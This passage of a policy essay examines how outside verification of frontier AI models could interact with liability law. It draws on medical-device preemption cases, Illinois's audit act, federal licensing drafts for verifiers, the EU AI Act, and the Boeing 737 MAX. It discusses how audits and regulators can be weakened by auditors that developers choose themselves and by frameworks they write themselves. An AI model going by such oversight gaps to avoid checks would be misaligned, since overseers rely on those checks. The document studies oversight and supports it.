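In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the limit on its label. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter before it went on sale. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred Riegel's claims about its design and label because federal law forbids states to add their own safety requirements for medical devices, and the Court treated a tort judgment as such a requirement.

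The protection depended on how thoroughly the FDA had examined the device. The Court noted that the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for this type of approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had let a patient sue over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared only because it was similar to one already on sale. That kind of review took an average of 20 hours.

The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug by a dangerous method. The manufacturer argued that the FDA's approval of the drug's label protected it from liability. The Court let Levine keep her award, partly because Congress had not written a preemption clause for prescription drugs like the one for medical devices. It also stressed that a manufacturer remains responsible for its label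 after approval and could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA.

That reasoning applies well to AI because a developer learns more about its model from complaints and usage logs after verification, and can change the model or its safeguards within days. An earlier certificate is therefore a poor reason to excuse a developer for a danger it discovered later.

An IVO's approval is also weaker evidence of safety than the FDA's. Unlike the FDA, which can keep a new device off the market, an IVO in California or Connecticut cannot stop a developer from releasing a model. The developer may also choose and pay the IVO. Protection as strong as Medtronic's would require a far more demanding check than either state has created.

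States have passed their own laws protecting approved products from lawsuits. In 1995, Michigan barred most lawsuits over FDA-approved drugs unless the company had deceived or bribed the agency. After Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, injured people could sue in other states but mostly not in Michigan. Michigan repealed the law in 2023.

Under Texas's more moderate rule, courts presume that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard for the relevant risk. The injured person can rebut this presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld important information from the government. The first ground would answer the Consumer Attorneys' worry about weak certifiers. Ohio's HB 628 does not include that ground, so a family could not rebut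 the presumption just by proving that the IVO's standard was inadequate.

### Protection without an outside check

Other laws and bills protect companies without requiring an outside examination. Ohio's 2018 data security law is the closest model. It gives a business an affirmative defence against claims that its poor security let hackers steal people's data. To qualify, the business must have followed a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

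To use the defence, the business has to prove in court that it followed the framework, and the plaintiff can challenge its evidence. The law does not require a certificate. Proving compliance in court is less convenient for the business than holding a certificate, but it makes the defence harder to abuse, because a company that wrote an excellent policy and ignored it would lose the defence.

The approach works for data security because experts broadly agree on the basic precautions, such as encrypting sensitive records. Frontier AI has no comparable framework for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. A law that accepted whatever framework a developer wrote for itself would let the developer choose the terms of its own defence.

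Some AI proposals would protect developers without independent verification. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress in June 2025, would shield developers from many civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish and update documents describing the model's design, tests and known limits, but nobody outside the company would have to confirm that they were true. The developer would lose the protection for recklessness or wilful misconduct. An injured patient could still sue the doctor, who would be expected to understand the tool. The bill has not become law.

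SB 3444, a 2026 Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, would have protected frontier developers from liability for much larger harms, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have qualified if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports, even if no outsider had checked them. The bill was roughly the reverse of Ball's variation for smaller incidents, because it would have removed liability for the worst harms and kept it for lesser ones. Illinois instead enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires outside audits and leaves existing remedies in place.

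Texas has enacted a narrower protection that applies only to state penalties. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain intentional misuses of AI. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, or through an internal review while substantially following NIST's guidance on AI risks. In Connecticut, a company cannot use even an outside verifier's findings to defend itself against the attorney general. The Texas rule encourages companies to look for problems, but it relies heavily on their own account of what they found.

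### How strong the protection should be

The legal protection must be large enough to attract developers but not so large that it makes them careless. The range between these limits can be narrow, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a developer's product causes $50 million of harm in an average year, and victims normally recover 60% of their losses. Certification costs $5 million a year. The developer could also add a safeguard that the verifier does not require. It would cost $2 million a year and prevent $5 million of harm. This example excludes any harm that certification itself prevents.

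| Share of losses victims recover after certification | Developer's saving from certification | Worth $5 million? | Developer's saving from the extra safeguard | Worth $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (no protection) | $0 | No | $3 million | Yes |
| 45% | $7.5 million | Yes | $2.25 million | Yes |
| 30% | $15 million | Yes | $1.5 million | No |
| 0% (immunity) | $30 million | Yes | $0 | No |

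The developer will seek certification only if the protection reduces recovery to below 50%, and will add the safeguard only if recovery stays above 40%. No legislature could set the protection that precisely, and it would be easier to make certification attractive in other ways. If a certificate were worth $6 million a year in new business or lower insurance premiums, the developer would seek it without any protection in court and would still have a good reason to add the safeguard.

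This favours starting by making verification admissible as evidence, as California and Connecticut have done. A jury can then give a lot of weight to a thorough and recent check and ignore a superficial one. But a developer cannot know in advance how much weight a jury will give its certificate, and Ball considers that uncertainty a serious problem. A safe harbour would remove it only by accepting the verifier's judgement before anyone knows how good the verifier is.

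A presumption could be useful if it concerned a fact that a verifier can reliably establish. For example, a court might presume that a developer ran the hacking test on the date in the verifier's report. The hospital could still argue that the test was too easy or that the developer ignored the result. The presumption would save both sides the expense of proving routine facts, without asking the verifier to decide whether the developer had been careful enough.

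Protection from punitive damages is another modest option. Under a 2021 Connecticut law, courts generally cannot award punitive damages after a data breach against a business that followed a recognised security framework, but victims can still recover their losses. A similar rule for AI would reduce developers' fear that an alarming test result will later look like proof of conscious disregard, which is one of the main reasons not to test. The developer should have to show the result to its verifier promptly and complete any correction before release. A developer that saw the result and released the model unchanged would remain exposed to punitive damages, just as a fleet company would if it kept its cars on the road after finding serious faults.

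## Voluntary and compulsory verification

Legal protection is meant to give developers a reason to hire a verifier. A government can instead ask them to hire one, require them to, or forbid them to release a model until it passes verification.

| Approach | Who takes part | Who stays out | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary scheme | Developers that expect to do well or need customers' trust | Any developer that would rather not face a check | Whatever the developer has agreed to, often a report to its own board |
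| Duty to be audited | Every developer above a legal threshold | Smaller developers, and foreign ones the state cannot reach | The developer can usually keep selling while the state decides whether to sue |
| Approval before release | Every developer of a covered model | Developers of smaller models, and any that break the law | The model stays off the market until it passes |

The developer in the hospital's case would hardly have volunteered for an outside check while it was rushing to launch, and a yearly audit might have come too late. Under a release rule, the developer could not have launched without the hacking test.

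### Volunteers and the White House accord

In theory, a voluntary scheme can draw in almost every developer if buyers assume that those who stay unverified have something to hide. The safest developer gets verified first. Buyers then think worse of the rest, so the next safest has a reason to join, and so on until only the worst remain outside. But few people ask for an audit report before choosing a chatbot, and bystanders such as the hospital's patients are not buyers.

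The most prominent voluntary scheme is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release.
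2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so the response to a bad finding depends on the board committee. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". A signatory that ignored it would break no rule, although one that falsely advertised an outside audit might face a consumer protection claim. Developers that did not sign, such as China's DeepSeek, have made no commitments under it.

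The accord also leaves "independent" undefined. Desai, whose company sells assessments of developers and would gain from stricter rules, points out that the accord does not specify who is qualified to assess a developer or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different checks. One might hire the firm that designed its controls and agree to exclude the largest risks. OpenAI says its agreements with four specialist assessors fulfil the accord, but another signatory could say the same of a brief visit from a general consultancy.

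The federal government also reviews models itself, and these reviews are voluntary too. Under an executive order of 2 June, it asks for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The framework for these reviews was confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump in September to publish it. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how demanding the reviews are or what happens when officials find a problem.

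California requires AI auditors to register but leaves audits voluntary for developers. AB 1405, enacted in September 2026, creates a state registry and bars unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Kalkar and colleagues give 2029 as the deadline for registering. The agency that runs the registry will also designate IVOs under SB 813. Designation is a stronger sign of quality than registration because an IVO has to demonstrate its expertise, independence and methods, while the registry will mainly show the state who is selling audits. Virginia has not gone that far, but it has commissioned a study of IVOs that could lead to a licensing bill in 2027.

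### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois was the first state to require AI developers to hire an outside auditor, through its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Levi and colleagues note that the act became law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. Da Costa reports in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* that OpenAI backed the bill and an industry trade group opposed it.

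The audit duty covers developers that have trained a model above the Act's computing threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue would not need an auditor, however capable its models were. It would still have to publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. The Act would not cover the software firm that built the office assistant, because that firm did not train the model.

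The Illinois General Assembly limited the audit to one section of the Act, which covers the developer's framework, its reports on new models, its summaries of risks from internal use and the truth of its safety statements. The audit does not cover the rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, which are in other sections. The auditor assesses the developer mainly against the developer's own framework and does not have to test a model or decide whether the framework is strict enough.

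The framework must describe how the developer manages risks from using its models internally, and its wording affects what an auditor can report after an attack like the one on Hugging Face. If the developer had promised to cut its test networks off from the internet, an auditor could report that it had not done so, but if it had promised only to "take appropriate precautions", the auditor might find no clear deviation.

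The Illinois Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it doesn't allow the fee to depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, can keep the same one indefinitely, and does not need the state's approval. Even Gujarat's original scheme limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same factory. The Illinois Act also does not expressly stop an auditor from selling the developer other services, though a court might treat a large consulting contract as a financial interest.

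The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. The Act does not mention interviews with staff, which could matter if a test was skipped and the only evidence is what an engineer remembers.

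The auditor's signed report must cover:

- whether the developer substantially complied, with an explanation of each material deviation and advice on improving compliance;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority;
- the people who carried out the audit and any conflicts of interest;
- the methods they used and the kind of information they reviewed.

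Only the developer is sure to receive the full report. The public, the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency get a redacted copy. The two state offices can request access to the report, but the Act still allows redactions. Another clause exempts any "unredacted version" the state holds from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes. The developer must normally describe and justify its redactions.

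The Act does not require the developer to correct a problem or stop selling the model after a bad report. Only the Attorney General can sue, and only for breaches that the Act penalises, such as failing to follow the framework. Because the fines are so small, bad publicity may be a greater threat to the developer.

Victims cannot sue under the Act, but they can use the report in an ordinary negligence case. The hospital could read in the published summary that the developer had skipped its hacking test, then ask the court to order disclosure of the full report. The developer must keep that report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterward. A developer worried about creating evidence against itself can decline a voluntary audit, but the law requires this one.

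### Federal licences for verifiers

Two proposals in Congress would create a national system of IVOs. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published as a discussion draft in June 2026, goes well beyond Illinois's law.

| | Illinois | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every year | Every six months, with extra checks on request |
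| Who may do it | A competent auditor with no financial interest in the developer | An IVO licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Main question | Did the developer follow its framework? | Did it follow its framework, and was the framework good enough? |
| Access | Necessary materials | Materials, staff and systems |
| Government receives | A redacted report | The full report |
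| Public receives | A summary and a redacted report | No audit report |

The IVO would judge a framework by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test resembles the Hand formula but can be much weaker. A model with $50 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because its expected loss is $10 billion. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would halve that risk, preventing $5 billion in expected harm. The Hand formula would require the safeguard, but the model would pass the draft's test without it.

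The draft handles change better. If an IVO learned that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to tell CAISI. The developer would then have seven days to respond and would have to attach the IVO's opinion of the developer's plan. CAISI could order another check after an incident, and it would have to revoke an IVO's licence if new technology made the IVO's methods obsolete.

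If a developer's breach of the audit rules posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO would have to refer it to the US Attorney General, who could seek a fine or an injunction. The consequences for less urgent problems are unclear. The audit section's penalties cover refusing an audit, denying access, failing to keep records, and missing or misleading reports to CAISI, but they do not expressly cover rejecting an IVO's advice. CAISI could write rules requiring some corrections, but until it did, a developer could fail an audit, report the failure honestly and keep selling its model.

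The draft would also bar states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Its definition of development includes evaluating a model and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds for release, so the ban would probably override much of Illinois's audit requirement. The draft would leave in place state rules on activities at or after release, laws that apply to everyone, and existing common-law remedies, so the hospital could still sue for negligence. The preemption and the IVO rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Since the first audit could come a year after enactment, a developer might go through only four or five audits before the rules expired.

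The Illinois Act lets developers comply by following any federal standard that the state designates as equivalent, but only if that standard includes independent audits at least as strict as the Act's own.

The second proposal is the FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026. Kalkar and colleagues report that it would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. Under the bill, CAISI would also develop evaluation frameworks and standards, which verifiers currently lack. In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed the bill as introduced and the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. Neither has become law, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill not yet enacted.

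### Europe's mixture of certificates and regulators

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses outside assessors for some AI systems and regulators for the most capable models. Some medical devices already need a certificate from a notified body, the kind of private organisation that certified PIP's quality system. For these devices, the notified body also checks the AI. The manufacturer cannot lawfully sell the device without the certificate, so this is a true release rule.

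For most other "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or pupils, the provider checks its own system against the Act and declares that it complies, without an outside assessor. A notified body must assess some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, if the provider has not fully applied official technical standards. These high-risk rules were due to take effect in stages from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them by up to 16 months.

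The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Illinois's threshold, poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but does not need a certificate before release. The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

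Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to use independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act. The EU regulator has strong powers once a problem is found, but the rules don't guarantee that an independent evaluator has looked for problems before a model's release.

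### Approval before release

In June 2026, Dario Amodei argued for aviation-style powers to block or reverse a model's release. Three months later he signed the White House accord but told reporters it was only "a start". Anthropic's own draft bill sets a threshold of imminent catastrophic risk, which makes it more cautious than the comparison with aviation suggests.

Compulsory verification before release suits harms that money cannot repair, because the check comes before the public is exposed. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer that delays a launch to fix a problem may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. The developer loses less by waiting if its rivals have to pass the same check.

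The power to reverse a release is less useful because nobody can recall published weights, although a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. Approval would have to come before risky internal use to cover attacks during testing, like the one on Hugging Face.

Wrongly failing a safe model also does more harm when models need approval before release. A developer can publish a rebuttal to a mistaken audit, but if an approval body makes the same mistake, the public loses a useful product for months. If release depended on a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones, the rule would block most dangerous models but also delay one in 20 safe ones.

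| Share of models that are dangerous | Dangerous models blocked, per 1,000 | Safe models blocked, per 1,000 | Share of blocked models that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 1% | 8 | 50 | 86% |

If dangerous models are rare, most of the models that a test blocks will be safe. Blocking them can still be worthwhile if one dangerous model could kill thousands of people, but not for milder harms. A sensible rule would therefore cover only the most serious risks and let a developer whose model fails request a second test.

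Approval also takes time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, about five years after Boeing applied. At the pace of the leading AI developers, a developer would have about two more models ready by the time one cleared even a four-month review.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows that the power to refuse approval doesn't guarantee a careful check. The FAA has long lacked the staff to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees in this programme. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who responded reported undue pressure.

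The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move part of the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about the change and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials.

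In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and 189 people died. An FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and many others grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

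An AI regulator would also be tempted to delegate, because most of the experts work for the developers. If officials approved a model mainly on the developer's own tests, the public might trust it more than the evidence justified. AI developers also commonly alter a system after its main safety review, as Boeing did with MCAS. A release rule would need to define which changes require a new check and make the developer report them to everyone who relied on the earlier check.

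Licensed IVOs would be more independent than Boeing's employees, who checked their own employer's aircraft. But an agency of 45 people could become as dependent on IVOs as the FAA was on Boeing. The agency would need enough experts to repeat some tests and recognise a poor evaluation.

The case also shows that release rules can be useful. Once the FAA acted, it kept the MAX out of service for 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software and pilots had new training. An auditor who could only publish a report could not have done that. In 2020 Congress kept the system of delegation but tightened it, so that the FAA now has to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act for it, and manufacturers must disclose more about systems like MCAS.

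### Cost, expertise and missing standards

Desai warns that expensive assessments could shut out smaller developers. This is a weak objection to the Illinois Act or the federal draft, since both require audits only of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It is a stronger objection to voluntary certificates. If large customers demand a certificate from every supplier, a ten-person company may have to pay for one even though no law requires it.

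The shortage of experts is more serious, but its size depends on how many developers the law covers. Suppose six developers each need two audits a year, and each audit takes six people four months, as Apollo's work at OpenAI did. That comes to 288 person-months a year, or 24 people working full time. The field could probably supply them, although finding enough specialists in subjects such as biological weapons would be harder. A duty covering thousands of companies that use AI would be impossible to staff in the near future.

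The lack of standards is the strongest of the three objections. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accounting. An AI auditor can learn from accountants' rules how to gather and record evidence, but not which hacking test is good enough. The only generally recognised framework for managing AI risks is a voluntary one that NIST published in 2023, according to the Transparency Coalition. The Center for Democracy and Technology says there is little agreement on what the key risks are.

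Illinois partly avoids this problem by asking auditors to compare a developer's conduct with its own promises, which they can do without agreeing on how safe a model should be. However, a developer with a weak framework can pass. Under the Great American AI Act draft, IVOs would assess whether the precautions are adequate, which matters more to the public, but two honest IVOs could reach different conclusions. Under a release rule, such a disagreement could decide whether a company may sell its main product, and the company would probably challenge the result in court.

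A legislature could start with a narrower rule that requires a licensed verifier to check a large developer's tests before it releases a model. The verifier would confirm that the developer had run every test its framework promised and that the results were within the framework's limits. It could do this quickly from raw results and computing records. In the hospital's case, the developer could not have launched the model until it had run the hacking test. To stop developers from promising fewer tests, the law would need to set a compulsory minimum, perhaps starting with tests for hacking and biological weapons, and a regulator could add to it as methods improved.
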